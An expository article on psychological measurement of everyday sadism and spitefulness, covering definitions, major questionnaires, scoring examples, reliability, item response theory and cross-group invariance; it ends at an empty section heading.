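# Measuring everyday sadism and spitefulness: questionnaires, behavioral tests and their limits

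## What sadism and spite are, and what a good measure must do

Everyday sadism is a lasting tendency, in people without a clinical diagnosis, to enjoy causing or watching the suffering of others. Spitefulness is a lasting willingness to accept some loss or harm to oneself in order to harm someone else. Psychologists count both among the "dark" personality traits, but were late to measure them. Research on sadism long dealt mostly with sex offenders. Buckels (2012), in *The pleasures of hurting others*, then proposed adding everyday sadism to three traits already studied together: psychopathy (callous and antisocial), narcissism (grandiose and self-important) and Machiavellianism (manipulative and exploitative). The four are now called the Dark Tetrad. When Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues (2014) wrote a spitefulness questionnaire for *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness*,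 they knew of no existing one.

Researchers use these measures mainly to study aggression, bullying and online trolling. Some people now also hope the measures might identify dangerous people before they gain great power, including control over advanced AI. Whether the measures can do this depends first on what they should detect.

Suppose Ruth and Martin are rivals for a promotion, and Ruth deletes Martin's project files the night before his presentation. Colleagues who find out might call her sadistic, spiteful, vengeful or merely ambitious, and the deletion alone fits all four descriptions.

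### Enjoyment without cost, cost without enjoyment

If Ruth is a sadist, she wants Martin's distress for its own sake. She need not have given up anything for it, or even have caused it. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* (Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer, 2023) distinguishes direct sadism, in which a person inflicts the pain, from vicarious sadism, in which she enjoys pain she had no part in. If a server fault had destroyed the files, a vicarious sadist would still have come early to watch Martin's distress.

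If Ruth is spiteful, it is because she was willing to lose something, perhaps a bonus that depended on Martin's project, so that he would lose too. She may have taken no pleasure in the result.

Psychologists disagree about whether pleasure alone defines sadism. Some add a motive of domination. The book chapter *Sadism: the Dark Tetrad*, for example, uses a broad definition in which people act cruelly "for pleasure or subjugation". The review *Sadism* (Foulkes, 2019) includes only pleasure, for three reasons. Every definition includes pleasure, but only some include power; work on the Dark Tetrad treats the enjoyment of cruelty as the defining feature of sadism; and people who hurt others for power may do so because they enjoy power. But the third reason makes it hard to say what evidence could ever show a motive of power without pleasure. Still, the narrow definition makes it clear what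 a measure should detect.

The pleasure also seems to depend on believing that the victim suffered. *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports eight studies with a total of 2,255 participants. More sadistic people felt better while being aggressive, but only to the extent that they believed the target had suffered. Afterwards their mood got worse. So a researcher who asks Ruth how she feels the next morning may miss the pleasure that defines the trait.

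A single act can be both sadistic and spiteful. In one of Buckels's experiments, several dark traits predicted unprovoked aggression when it took no work, but only sadists would work for the chance to hurt an innocent person. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain* describes this as a motivation to inflict suffering "even at a personal cost". A sadist who works for this pleasure has also behaved spitefully, at least if only material gains can offset the effort.

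### Must spite cost something?

Most technical definitions of spite require that the spiteful person also be harmed. As Marcus and colleagues recount, the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton described spite in 1970 as behaviour with negative consequences for both actor and recipient. The economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher likewise require that the spiteful person lower someone else's payoff at a cost to himself. Marcus and colleagues adopt this narrow sense because, without the self-harm, nothing separates spite from ordinary selfishness, hostility, aggression or sadism. They add that the self-harm need not be masochistic, because the person accepts it only as a means of hurting the other.

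Some experimenters define spite more broadly, without requiring any sacrifice. In a 2012 study that Marcus and colleagues discuss, Kimbrough and Reiss let bidders raise the price that an opponent would pay, at no cost or risk to themselves, and counted doing so as spite. The broader definition is useful because a person who harms others whenever she loses nothing by it is worth knowing about, and a strict requirement of sacrifice would miss her. The sacrifice can also be very small, as in some items on the Marcus questionnaire that involve only taking extra time to leave a parking space.

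A simple model from economics helps here. Write a person's satisfaction with an outcome as

U = own payoff + a × other's payoff

The weight *a* is how much the chooser values a dollar for the other person relative to a dollar for himself. An altruist has a positive *a*, an indifferent person has *a* = 0, and spite is a negative *a*. In an example that Marcus and colleagues draw from game theory, a player prefers $4 for himself and $1 for the other player to $5 for each. The first option gives U = 4 + *a* and the second gives U = 5 + 5*a*, so he prefers the first only if *a* is below −1/4. In general, a person will pay a cost *c* to inflict a loss *h* only if *a* is below −*c*/*h*.

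On this model the narrow and wide definitions look less like rival theories and more like different thresholds on one scale. A free act of harm shows only that *a* is not positive. Someone with *a* at exactly zero might do it out of boredom or by mistake. A costly act shows that *a* is negative and puts a limit on how small it can be. That seems a good reason to keep the cost in the definition of spitefulness, while treating free harm as weaker evidence of the same disposition. (Experimenters can estimate *a* from people's choices in games played for money.)

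The model is limited, particularly for sadism, because it includes only payoffs, while a sadist cares about suffering. One could add a term for the other person's suffering, with a positive weight for sadists, but money is an imperfect measure of suffering. A rich player may not mind losing ten dollars, while Martin could be in despair over files with no cash value. U also ranks options without representing feelings, so two people with the same ranking may differ entirely in whether they enjoy what they chose.

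### Callousness, revenge and ambition

A callous Ruth would not care whether Martin suffered. She would delete his files to get the promotion and feel no guilt, but she would not do it for fun. Siamro and Jordan (2025), in *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, argue that low scores on empathy questionnaires seem to reflect this indifference, and that enjoying another's pain is a separate tendency. They give this as one reason empathy scores predict aggression so weakly.

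The distinction is clearer in theory than in data. Marcus and colleagues found that spitefulness correlated with scores on a callousness scale at .65 among students and .71 among online participants. Quinapanta-Castro, Suárez López and colleagues (2026), in *Psychopathy and Sadism*, report correlations of .94 to .98 between psychopathy and everyday sadism in a non-forensic group, after correcting for measurement error. Because of such overlap, some researchers propose that a single general tendency, the Dark Factor, underlies all such traits.

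Vengefulness is a disposition to harm people in return for a perceived wrong. In the model, Ruth's *a* for Martin would turn negative after he slighted her, but might be positive for everybody else. Fehr and Fischbacher's spiteful person, by contrast, always puts a negative value on the payoffs of the people he compares himself with. Sadism and revenge tend to go together. Mcneill (2017), in *What leads certain people to seek vengeance?*, reports on a study led by the psychologist David Chester in which sadism was the dominant trait behind revenge-seeking. But Chester, DeWall and Enjaian found that sadism predicted aggression against innocent targets as well as provocateurs, whereas a pure taste for revenge would predict aggression only against provocateurs.

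Aggression can also be a means to an end. Ruth may simply want the job. Costly aggression can be a means too, if it earns her a reputation as someone not to cross, so some economists insist that an act is spiteful only if it brings no material reward, now or later. Marcus and colleagues were unsure whether Machiavellian people would score high on spitefulness, because such people look after their own interests. These people did score high, and the researchers suggest that spiteful tactics may serve long-term goals. If so, a high spitefulness score does not by itself show a wish to harm others at a net loss to oneself.

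Many motives could explain a single act, so the useful question is what Ruth would do if the circumstances changed. The table assumes only one motive at a time.

| Change in the situation | Sadistic | Spiteful | Vengeful | Self-interested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth can gain nothing from Martin's failure | Still acts | Still acts | Still acts | Stops |
| The act costs her more than she could gain | Acts if the pleasure is worth it | Still acts, up to a limit | Acts if the grievance is strong enough | Stops |
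| Martin will lose the project but will not be upset | Loses interest | Still acts | May hold back, if she wants him to feel it | Still acts |
| Martin has never wronged her | Still acts | May still act | Stops | Still acts |

No office will run these experiments, but researchers can run similar ones in a laboratory, or try to approximate them with questionnaires that have people imagine the circumstances or recall how they behaved. Even a perfect set of answers about Martin would describe only Ruth's attitude to one man. To call her sadistic or spiteful, an observer would need to see the same pattern toward different targets and over a long period.

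### Clinical and sexual sadism

The word "everyday" distinguishes the trait from two older psychiatric categories. One of them, sadistic personality disorder, appeared in the 1980s in an appendix to the American diagnostic manual, the DSM, as a proposal needing more study. Later editions dropped it. Psychiatrists doubted that it was distinct from antisocial and narcissistic personality disorders. Foulkes also reports concerns about stigma and about lawyers using the label to reduce a defendant's responsibility.

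Sexual sadism disorder, which concerns sexual arousal at another person's pain, is still in the manual. The diagnosis requires serious distress or disruption in the person's own life, or harm to others, so neither a sexual interest in pain nor consensual practice is enough. Foulkes cites early community studies in which people who engaged in consensual sadistic sex tended not to be cruel outside it. Sexual sadism and cruelty outside sex went together more often among sex offenders. In one sample, 46.4 percent of those with sexual sadism also met the criteria for sadistic personality disorder. Questions about sex are therefore a poor way to measure everyday sadism.

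### Suffering that seems deserved

Imagine now that Martin had stolen Ruth's work for years, and that she is delighted to see him humiliated. Is that sadism?

One can argue that her pleasure is sadistic because she enjoys his suffering, whatever her reasons. One can also argue that she takes pleasure in justice, and that his suffering shows her it has been done. *Non-Sadistic Pleasure from Pain?*, a University of Alabama thesis, examines this second possibility. Its 604 participants completed measures of everyday sadism, read about the pain of wrongdoers, and reported how much pleasure they felt. Earlier work had attributed such pleasure to callousness, a desire to harm or a wish to dominate, but the thesis predicted that it could serve partly to signal a person's moral identity.

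In principle, Ruth's reaction could show which reading is right. If she cares about justice, she should be satisfied when Martin confesses, returns the credit and loses the promotion, even if he takes it all calmly. If she is disappointed that he did not cry, his suffering mattered to her in its own right. A good measure should therefore include questions about both innocent and guilty targets and score them separately. The questions about guilty targets matter because someone who enjoys only suffering she thinks is deserved can still do a great deal of damage if she is quick to decide who deserves it.

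### Reliability, validity and the size of an effect

A good measure must be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent scores. Researchers usually report internal consistency, or alpha, which measures how strongly the items of one scale correlate with each other and normally falls between 0 and 1. Retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. The final 17-item Spitefulness Scale of Marcus and colleagues had an alpha of .94, which is very high, while a four-item narcissism subscale in the same study had an alpha of only .47.

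A scale can be highly reliable and still not measure the trait it is named after, in which case it lacks validity. On one item of the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale, respondents report whether anger ever makes them want to harm someone, and Foulkes points out that this has more to do with temper than with sadism. A questionnaire made up of such items could have an excellent alpha but measure anger. Researchers therefore check whether a score agrees with other measures of the same trait (convergent validity) and differs from measures of other traits (discriminant validity). They also compare scores with behaviour, with mixed results. Lobbestael and colleagues note that high scorers on sadism scales do not always behave sadistically.

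A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two scores rise and fall together. Spitefulness and self-reported aggression correlated at .52 among the students in the Marcus study. Squaring .52 shows that the two scores share about 27 percent of their variation, which is a strong result for personality research. But if both scores follow a bell curve and we guessed that everyone in the upper half for spitefulness was also in the upper half for aggression, we would be right about two times in three, compared with one time in two by tossing a coin.

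Effect size describes how big a difference is, not how sure we can be that it exists. The common measure, *d*, is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the spread of scores within the groups. Men in the Marcus study were more spiteful than women on average, by *d* = .30, and with 1,243 participants this difference was very unlikely to be chance. But if we picked one man and one woman at random, the man would be more spiteful only about 58% of the time.

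### Comparing groups and judging one person

A test can be reliable enough for research but not for a decision about Ruth. Each person's score contains some random error, from a misread item or a bad mood, and in a group these errors mostly cancel. The average of 400 people has a twentieth of the random error in a single score, but a decision about Ruth would rest on her score alone. Even at an alpha of .94, the usual margin of error is about half a standard deviation either way, so a person who scores exactly average could really be anywhere from roughly the 32nd to the 68th percentile. At .47 the margin is nearly one and a half standard deviations, and we would learn very little about Ruth from her score.

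That calculation also understates the possible error, because it covers only random error between items and leaves out changes from month to month and dishonesty. If everyone understates their cruelty by the same amount, a comparison between two groups is unaffected. If Ruth understates hers more than other people do, she gets a lower score, and no one can tell from the score that she did so. She would also have much more reason to understate it to an employer than in an anonymous survey. A scale may thus be good enough to establish, in a sample of a thousand, that sadistic people do more online trolling, and still be of little use to an employer judging Ruth.

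## Choosing and scoring a sadism questionnaire

A psychologist who wanted to measure Ruth's sadism could choose from five main questionnaires. In each, Ruth would rate statements about herself. The questionnaires are based on different definitions of sadism, so she could score high on one and near the average on another.

### The main questionnaires

O'Meara, Davies and Hammond presented the ten-item Short Sadistic Impulse Scale (SSIS) in *The Psychometric Properties and Utility of the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale (SSIS)* (2011). They took the items from a longer scale of sadistic attitudes and behaviours, and the answers add up to one score. In *Principal Components Analysis of the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale* (2018), Jobe, Lee and colleagues unexpectedly found a second component in the answers, which suggests that the ten items do not all measure the same thing. They proposed a four-item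 version.

The Varieties of Sadistic Tendencies (VAST) has 16 items and gives separate scores for direct and vicarious sadism. The Comprehensive Assessment of Sadistic Tendencies (CAST) has 18 items and further divides direct sadism into verbal and physical. Buckels and Paulhus circulated the CAST in 2014 as an unpublished instrument, so some of the evidence about it comes from studies of other topics, such as *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (Wehner, Ziegler and colleagues, 2022), a German study of fire setting.

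Plouffe, Saklofske and Smith thought the older sadism scales were narrow and repetitive, and wanted a short one to use alongside an existing questionnaire on the other three dark traits. In *The Assessment of Sadistic Personality* (2017), they tested 20 draft items on 199 students. The finished questionnaire, the ASP, has nine items. In *A Psychometric Investigation of the Assessment of Sadistic Personality* (2019), Plouffe, Smith and Saklofske tested it on 638 Canadian students.

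The Short Dark Tetrad (SD4) covers all four traits in 28 items, seven of them on sadism. The sadism items are meant to overlap as little as possible with the other three traits.

The table's alphas for the SSIS and VAST come from 392 American adults studied by Siamro and Jordan, and those for the CAST and ASP come from the 638 Canadian students. The SD4 range covers all four of its scales and comes from *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy*.

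| Questionnaire | Sadism items | Answers | Scores | Sample item | Alpha | Factor structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIS | 10 | Yes/no at first, now often 1–5 | One total | "I have fantasies which involve hurting people" | .82 | Meant as one factor; one analysis found two components |
| VAST | 16 | 1–7 | Direct, vicarious | "I never said mean things to my parents" (reverse-keyed) | .73 direct, .81 vicarious | Vicarious items group with items on enjoying misfortune |
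| CAST | 18 | 1–5 or 1–7 | Verbal, physical, vicarious | "I enjoy physically hurting people" | .82, .82, .83 | Three related factors |
| ASP | 9, or 8 in the revised version | 1–5 | One total | "Being mean to others can be exciting" | .87 | One factor; the ninth item fits badly |
| SD4, sadism part | 7 | 1–5 | One total | "I know how to hurt someone with words alone" | .72 to .87 | One of four factors |

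The alphas are too similar to settle the choice. The content of the items matters more.

### Enjoying violence on a screen

Vicarious sadism scales include items about violent entertainment, such as a CAST item about liking realistic spurts of blood in video games, but someone who enjoys such entertainment may have no wish to hurt anyone. In the 2019 study by Plouffe and colleagues, students who scored higher on verbal or physical sadism tended to be less agreeable (*r* = −.27 and −.25), while vicarious sadism was almost unrelated to agreeableness (*r* = −.05). Wehner and colleagues found that physical sadism was associated with both an interest in fire and having deliberately set one, while vicarious sadism was associated only with the interest. However, only 16 of their 222 students had ever set a fire, so the finding about fire setting is weak.

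Siamro and Jordan pooled items from eight questionnaires about enjoying others' misfortune or resenting their success, and used factor analysis to see which items people answered in similar ways. The VAST's direct items grouped with the SSIS, while its vicarious items grouped with schadenfreude, or pleasure in misfortunes that happen to others. Researchers should therefore report direct and vicarious scores separately, because a single total could rank a fan of horror films above a person who torments her colleagues.

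Vicarious sadism is still important. If Ruth would come in early to watch Martin's distress, that fits the definition of everyday sadism. But nobody suffers in a video game, so items about games are poor evidence of how she would react to Martin.

In October 2025, Siamro and Jordan published their own questionnaire, the Various Indices of Counter-Empathy (VICE), which comes closer. Its three ten-item scales measure schadenfreude, displeasure at other people's good fortune, and "affective sadism", which is taking pleasure in making upset people feel worse or in spoiling the mood of happy ones. Affective sadism items usually mention the victim's feelings, as in "I like to kick people when they're down". The scale correlates at .58 with the VAST's direct scale and at .45 with the SSIS. It is related to everyday sadism but narrower, since it leaves out cruelty that is not a response to the victim's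 emotions.

When the researchers mixed the three scales' items instead of presenting them in blocks, the correlations between the scales rose sharply. Results from a shuffled VICE are therefore not comparable with the published ones.

### What the wording commits people to

Someone who never hits anyone but enjoys humiliating people in meetings would score high for verbal sadism and low for physical sadism on the CAST. On the SSIS, the same person would have to decide whether "I have hurt people for my own enjoyment" includes humiliation. Direct verbal and direct physical sadism correlated at .58 among the Canadian students, so a person's score on one is only a rough guide to their score on the other.

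Some items also leave the motive unclear. An ASP item about mocking people to show them who is in control fits the ASP's definition of sadism, which includes cruelty for domination as well as pleasure. So does an SSIS item about humiliating others to keep them in line. But if sadism is defined by enjoyment, a bully who humiliates people only to control them would score too high. The review *Sadism* also objects to the ASP's items on lack of empathy, which it considers closer to psychopathy. It describes one short scale, part of the Social Reward Questionnaire, in which every item starts with "I enjoy", but one of those items is about being nice to people only for gain, which is closer to Machiavellianism.

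Items about past acts are more concrete than items about feelings, and so perhaps harder to misread, but the answers depend on opportunity. An eighteen-year-old who has never had power over anyone may truthfully deny ever humiliating people to keep them in line. Someone who was cruel at school and now regrets it may also answer truthfully, and admit to it. Items that begin "I enjoy" avoid these problems, but they require people to know what they enjoy and admit it.

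Agreeing with a blunt statement is clear evidence of sadism, but hardly anyone agrees, and answers to blunt statements are easy to fake. Milder statements divide people more evenly but measure something less serious. One example is the SD4 item about knowing how to hurt someone with words. *Sadism* points out that everyone has this ability, and a person could agree with the item without ever using the ability or wanting to.

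### One questionnaire, several ways of answering

With yes/no answers, Ruth must mark a faint impulse as either present or absent. Graded answers let her show how far each statement applies, and ten items rated from 1 to 5 allow 41 different totals, compared with 11 for ten yes/no items. It is uncertain whether graded answers are also more reliable. The original yes/no SSIS had an alpha of .86, and a version with seven possible answers reached .93 in a study of terrorist propaganda, *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits* (Braddock, Schumann and colleagues, 2022). But versions with five answers have mostly ranged from .80 to .88, in different samples.

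Comparing scores can be misleading because response formats vary. Suppose Ruth's total on the SSIS is 12. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* (2026) scores "unlike me" as 1 and "like me" as 2, so 12 would mean that two of the ten statements fit her. On the common scale from 1 to 5, 12 is almost the lowest possible total. In *Everyday Sadism as a Predictor of Rape Myth Acceptance and Perception of Harassment*, 1 stands for strong agreement, so 12 would be close to the most sadistic score possible.

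### Scoring Ruth

Suppose Ruth fills in the nine-item ASP, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree". Agreeing with any of the first eight items raises the sadism score. Her answers to those eight are 3, 2, 4, 1, 3, 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 20.

The ninth item, "I would not purposely hurt anybody, even if I didn't like them", is reverse-keyed. Agreement counts against sadism, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. Ruth agrees (4), so she scores 6 − 4 = 2 on this item. Her total is 22, where possible totals run from 9 to 45. A scorer who forgot to reverse the item would give her 24, and would give 13 instead of 9 to a person who strongly rejected all cruelty.

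Among the 638 students the mean was 17.0 and the standard deviation 6.5. Ruth's distance from the mean is therefore

(22 − 17.0) / 6.5 = 0.77 standard deviations.

If the scores followed a bell curve, she would be at about the 78th percentile. With the students' alpha of .87, random error alone gives a margin of about 4.6 points either way, so her true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 17, the average, to about 27, which fewer than one student in ten would exceed.

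Her position also depends on the comparison group. Galán, Pineda and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of dark personality and pornography on sexual aggression beliefs*, gave a Spanish version to 598 adults and numbered the answers from 0 to 4, so Ruth's 22 becomes 22 − 9 = 13. The adults' mean was 5.31 and the standard deviation was 5.06, which puts Ruth 1.5 standard deviations above average, about twice as far as in the Canadian sample. The Canadians were students with an average age of 18.5, while the Spanish adults were about 31 on average. Neither sample represents a country or the people Ruth works with, so a report of her percentile should name the group.

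The ninth item is also a problem because it is only weakly related to the trait that the items share. Its factor loading, which measures the strength of that relationship, was .26 in the 2019 study, while the other eight ranged from .64 to .91. Plouffe, Kowalski and colleagues (2022) dropped the item in *The Revised Assessment of Sadistic Personality (ASP-8)*. Part of their explanation is that people low in sadism still tended to agree with the statement, which is an odd objection because those people should agree with it. A more likely problem is that some respondents overlook the "not". The 2019 paper notes that negatively worded items can be ambiguous and can produce patterns in the answers that are unrelated to the items' content.

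Without the item, Ruth's score is the mean of her other eight answers, 20/8 = 2.5, and the nine-item norms no longer apply. The revised version also has no reverse-worded item left, so a person who agrees with every statement without reading gets the highest possible score, and a scorer can't spot this from a contradictory answer.

### Why the average is not the middle

Most of the Spanish scores must be near the bottom of the range, with a long tail of higher scores. The mean was 5.31 and the standard deviation was 5.06, so a bell curve would put about 15 percent of people below zero, which is impossible.

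The Canadian scores are also lopsided, if less so. To see roughly how much this matters, we can replace the bell curve with a lopsided one (a gamma distribution) that starts at 9 and has the same mean and standard deviation. It won't fit the actual scores exactly, but it must be closer than a symmetrical curve. A student with the average score of 17 would then be above about 61 percent of the others, and Ruth would move up a little, to about the 82nd percentile. The largest change is at the top, where the bell curve puts about 2 percent of people at 30 or above and the lopsided curve puts about 5 percent. Using a bell curve to convert scores to percentiles therefore underestimates how common very high scores are.

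The VICE's affective sadism scale shows how little low scores can reveal. In five samples, average scores ran from 1.26 to 1.38 on a scale from 1 to 7. The first sample had a mean of 1.26 and a standard deviation of 0.45, almost exactly what would result if three-quarters of the students marked 1 for every item and the rest marked 2. The real answers were surely more varied, but the example shows how small the differences are. Whether a student marks 1 or 2 for a statement about tormenting sad people may depend on how emphatically the student tends to answer. Two students at the 40th and 60th percentiles of actual sadism could easily give identical answers.

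Alpha doesn't reveal this problem, because it summarises a whole sample and a few people who score high on every item can raise it a great deal. The same scale had alphas of .87 to .94. The margin of error calculated from alpha is also an average, so it may be wrong for people at a particular level of the trait.

A mean can hide the high scorers, who matter most. Another of the VICE samples, of 331 Canadian adults, had a mean of 1.29, close to the students' 1.26, but a standard deviation of 0.64. These figures would result if, for example, 83 percent of people answered 1 to every item and the other 17 percent averaged 2.7. Fewer of the adults than of the students score above the minimum, but those who do score further above it. For a rare and harmful trait, it is therefore worth also reporting the median and the share of people above several score levels.

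Milder items would spread scores out more. The VICE's schadenfreude scale, which asks about things like "fail" videos and losing at a casino, had means between 2.25 and 3.08. But measuring more precisely who likes "fail" videos does little to identify cruel people. Blunt items may be better for that purpose because they distinguish among the highest scorers, though norms at that level rest on very few respondents, since the top one percent of 638 students is six people.

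### Comparing men with women, and one country with another

Men score higher on sadism questionnaires. Among the Spanish adults Galán and colleagues studied, the correlation between sex and ASP score was .29. About a quarter of them were men, so this corresponds to a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. Men may actually be more sadistic, or they may answer some items differently from women for other reasons.

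Researchers examine this by testing measurement invariance, usually in three steps. They first check that the items form the same factors in both groups. They then check for metric invariance, which means that each item is related to the trait equally strongly in both groups. Finally, they check for scalar invariance, which means that a man and a woman with the same level of sadism should, on average, give the same answer to each item. Without scalar invariance, a difference between the groups' averages may come partly from the wording of the items.

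In their 2019 study, Plouffe and colleagues found metric but not scalar invariance between men and women, which means that some items draw higher answers from one sex even at the same level of the trait. They had predicted this because men score higher, but a real sex difference in sadism would not cause it, since the model allows the two groups to have different average levels of the trait. The researchers tested the ASP together with 27 items on the other dark traits, so those items may be partly responsible. Until someone identifies the items that caused the failure, the size of the sex difference on the ASP remains uncertain.

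Translation raises the same problem. For the Italian SSIS in *Dark Tetrad personality traits and attitudes supportive of vindictive rape* (2025), two translators worked independently, the team merged their versions, and a third translator who had not seen the original translated the result back into English. This procedure catches mistakes, but neither it nor the Italian scale's alpha of .80 can establish that an Italian and an American who are equally sadistic would get the same score.

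The largest direct test is a 2022 study by Plouffe and colleagues, which compared eight-item ASP responses from 264 Canadian students with those from adults in Britain, Greece, Russia and Serbia. Alphas ranged from .84 to .91. A single factor fitted the Serbian answers well on all the statistical measures used, but in the other four countries it fitted well on some and poorly on one. The researchers attributed the poor fit to a known weakness of that measure in small models.

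Full scalar invariance held only between Canada and Britain. The researchers had to let two of the eight items differ for Greece, one for Russia and three for Serbia. Even then, the Greek and Russian results slightly exceeded one of the limits the researchers had set for an acceptable difference.

The Canadians scored higher on sadism than all four other groups, although the researchers had expected Russians and Serbs to score higher. Differences between the samples make it rash to conclude anything about Canada. The Canadians were students of about 19, while the average ages elsewhere ran from 28 to 37. Nearly half the Canadians were men, compared with about a third or fewer of the British, Greeks and Russians. The sex ratio cannot explain the gap with Serbia, which was the largest of the four, because half of the Serbian sample were men. Age might explain it, but the study has no Canadian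 adults of the same age as the Serbs for comparison.

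## Choosing and scoring a spitefulness questionnaire

A psychologist who wanted to measure Ruth's spitefulness would have much less choice. Gordon and Birney (2024), in *Self-reported spite predicts spiteful behavior in an online crowd-sourced sample*, describe Marcus and colleagues' Spitefulness Scale as the only widely used measure, and found that its scores predicted whether people would pay to destroy someone else's money. So the practical questions are how good its 17 items are and what a high total means.

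### From 31 items to 17

The researchers began with 31 one-sentence items. Each describes an act or preference that harms someone else and also has a downside for the respondent, such as lost money, pain, a damaged reputation or inconvenience. Respondents rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first respondents were 946 students at two American universities and 297 American adults recruited online, and both groups were mostly women.

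Adding the answers into one total makes sense only if the items mostly measure one thing. In a factor analysis of the students' answers, the largest factor accounted for about 31 percent of the variation and the next largest for about 8 percent. This ratio of nearly four to one exceeds the common rule-of-thumb minimum of three to one. The researchers then used item response theory to decide which items to keep.

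### What each item adds

Item response theory models the chance that a person with a given level of a trait will give a particular answer to a particular item. Marcus and colleagues used a version for ordered answers, the graded response model:

P(answer higher than k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − b_k)))

Here θ is the person's spitefulness, in standard deviations above or below the average student. Each item has four thresholds, *b*₁ to *b*₄, because there are four steps between five possible answers. The threshold *b*₃, for example, is the level of spitefulness at which a person has an even chance of going past the neutral answer and agreeing. The item's discrimination, *s*, determines how steeply that chance rises near the threshold. (Papers usually call it *a*, but that letter already stands for the weight on another person's payoff.)

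One item on the scale describes accepting a punch if someone the respondent dislikes would receive two. Its discrimination is 2.24 and its thresholds are 0.06, 1.02, 1.63 and 2.57. Another describes taking extra time to leave a parking space because another driver seems to want it. Its discrimination is 1.39 and its thresholds are −0.18, 1.37, 2.33 and 3.57. The figures below are calculated from the formula. "Information" measures how precisely an answer locates the person on the trait. It equals one divided by the square of the standard error, and information from different items adds up.

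| Spitefulness (θ) | Chance of agreeing: punch | Chance of agreeing: parking | Information: punch | Information: parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | under 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 (average) | 3% | 4% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 20% | 14% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 70% | 39% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 96% | 72% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The punch item is about two and a half times as useful as the parking item for measuring people between the average level of spitefulness and two standard deviations above it. Neither item is much use one standard deviation below average, because nearly everyone at that level disagrees with both. The other items show a similar pattern, so the scale separates fairly spiteful people from very spiteful ones better than it separates kind people from very kind ones. This is an advantage when the aim is to find dangerous people.

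The 17 items the researchers kept have discriminations from 1.06 to 2.84, while the highest among the 14 they dropped was .87. They dropped eight of the ten reverse-keyed items in the original pool, and the two they kept have the lowest discriminations in the final scale.

Two of the items show why. Agreeing with the first, which the researchers kept, means believing that it is sometimes worth suffering a little to see others receive the punishment they deserve. Agreeing with the second, which they dropped, means *not* being willing to suffer a little to see this. Once the second is reverse-scored, the two should behave almost identically, but the first had a factor loading of .70 and the second only .13. Many respondents probably missed the "not", as some people may do on the ASP. I think that is more likely than their holding two nearly unrelated attitudes to the same thing.

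### What a total means

A psychologist reverses the scores on two of the 17 answers, then adds up all 17 for a total between 17 and 85. Interpreting the total is harder. In GBH's *Why are we spiteful even though it bites us back* (2014), Marcus admitted that he didn't really know what a five-point difference between two people on an aggressiveness scale meant, and one could ask the same about spitefulness scores.

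Item response theory gives a partial answer. Using the published values for all 17 items, its formula gives an expected total of about 22 for a student one standard deviation below average in spitefulness, 30 for an average student, 43 for one standard deviation above and 58 for two above. A five-point difference therefore represents more than half a standard deviation near the bottom of this range but only about a third near the top.

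If Ruth's total is 43, she is more spiteful than most students, but her average answer is only 2.5, between "disagree" and neutral. Someone who marked neutral for every item would get 51, about one and a half standard deviations above average. Someone who agreed with every item without reading it would get 64, higher than almost any honest student would score. A psychologist should therefore look at the individual answers before deciding that a high total shows spite.

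The scale is also less precise than its alpha of .94 suggests. That figure is an "ordinal" alpha, which estimates how consistent people's answers would be on a continuous scale instead of a five-point one, and it is usually higher than the ordinary alpha. *Refinement of the Spitefulness Construct*, a master's thesis (Covarrubias-Paniagua, 2020), reports an ordinary alpha of .81 for the same 17 items. At .81, the margin of error on a person's score is about ±0.85 standard deviations, compared with about ±0.5 at .94. The thesis sampled 156 students at one university, 96 percent of them women, and this lack of variety may have lowered its alpha.

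### Who scores high

The table gives the main correlations from Marcus and colleagues. The psychopathy rows come from one questionnaire, which 556 of the students and all the online adults completed. The two agreeableness figures come from different questionnaires, and the student figure is based on 390 students.

| Trait | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | .52 | .58 |
| Psychopathy: callousness | .65 | .71 |
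| Psychopathy: manipulation | .48 | .61 |
| Psychopathy: criminal tendencies | .53 | .50 |
| Psychopathy: erratic lifestyle | .22 | .43 |
| Agreeableness | −.40 | −.37 |
| Proneness to guilt | −.51 | −.48 |

Spitefulness was more strongly correlated with callousness than with the thrill-seeking and impulsiveness of an erratic lifestyle, which fits the idea that spiteful acts are usually deliberate. The researchers expected spiteful people to be more prone to shame, but the correlations were close to zero. People prone to shame also tend to be prone to guilt, and once the researchers statistically removed the influence of guilt, shame did correlate with spitefulness (.27 and .38). The researchers acknowledge that all these figures come from self-reports, so people's general willingness to admit to bad behaviour could have inflated some of them.

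Scores differed between men and women, and older adults scored lower than younger ones (*r* = −.27 in the online sample). Students scored higher than the online adults (*d* = .34), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age. Members of ethnic minorities scored higher than white participants (*d* = .30).

Marcus and colleagues tested the items for measurement invariance and found no biased items, but their limit was lenient. They counted an item as biased only if its test statistic exceeded about 77 to 83, whereas an ordinary correction for testing 17 items would put the limit near 16. With that stricter limit, every item would still pass for sex and for ethnicity, where the largest values were 14.0 and 12.8, but one item, about enjoying the failures of disliked people, would fail in the comparison between students and online adults.

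The wording therefore probably doesn't cause the ethnic gap, but the gap is still unexplained. The minority group combined Black, Hispanic, Asian and other participants, so the figure doesn't describe any one of these groups. Gordon and Birney (2025), in *Spite and Science-Denial*, argue that spite is a response to competition and disadvantage. If so, a difference between groups could reflect their circumstances rather than a fixed difference in character. In one of their studies, with 405 British adults, people who did a task designed to provoke spite reported more spite.

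### Do the items fit the definition?

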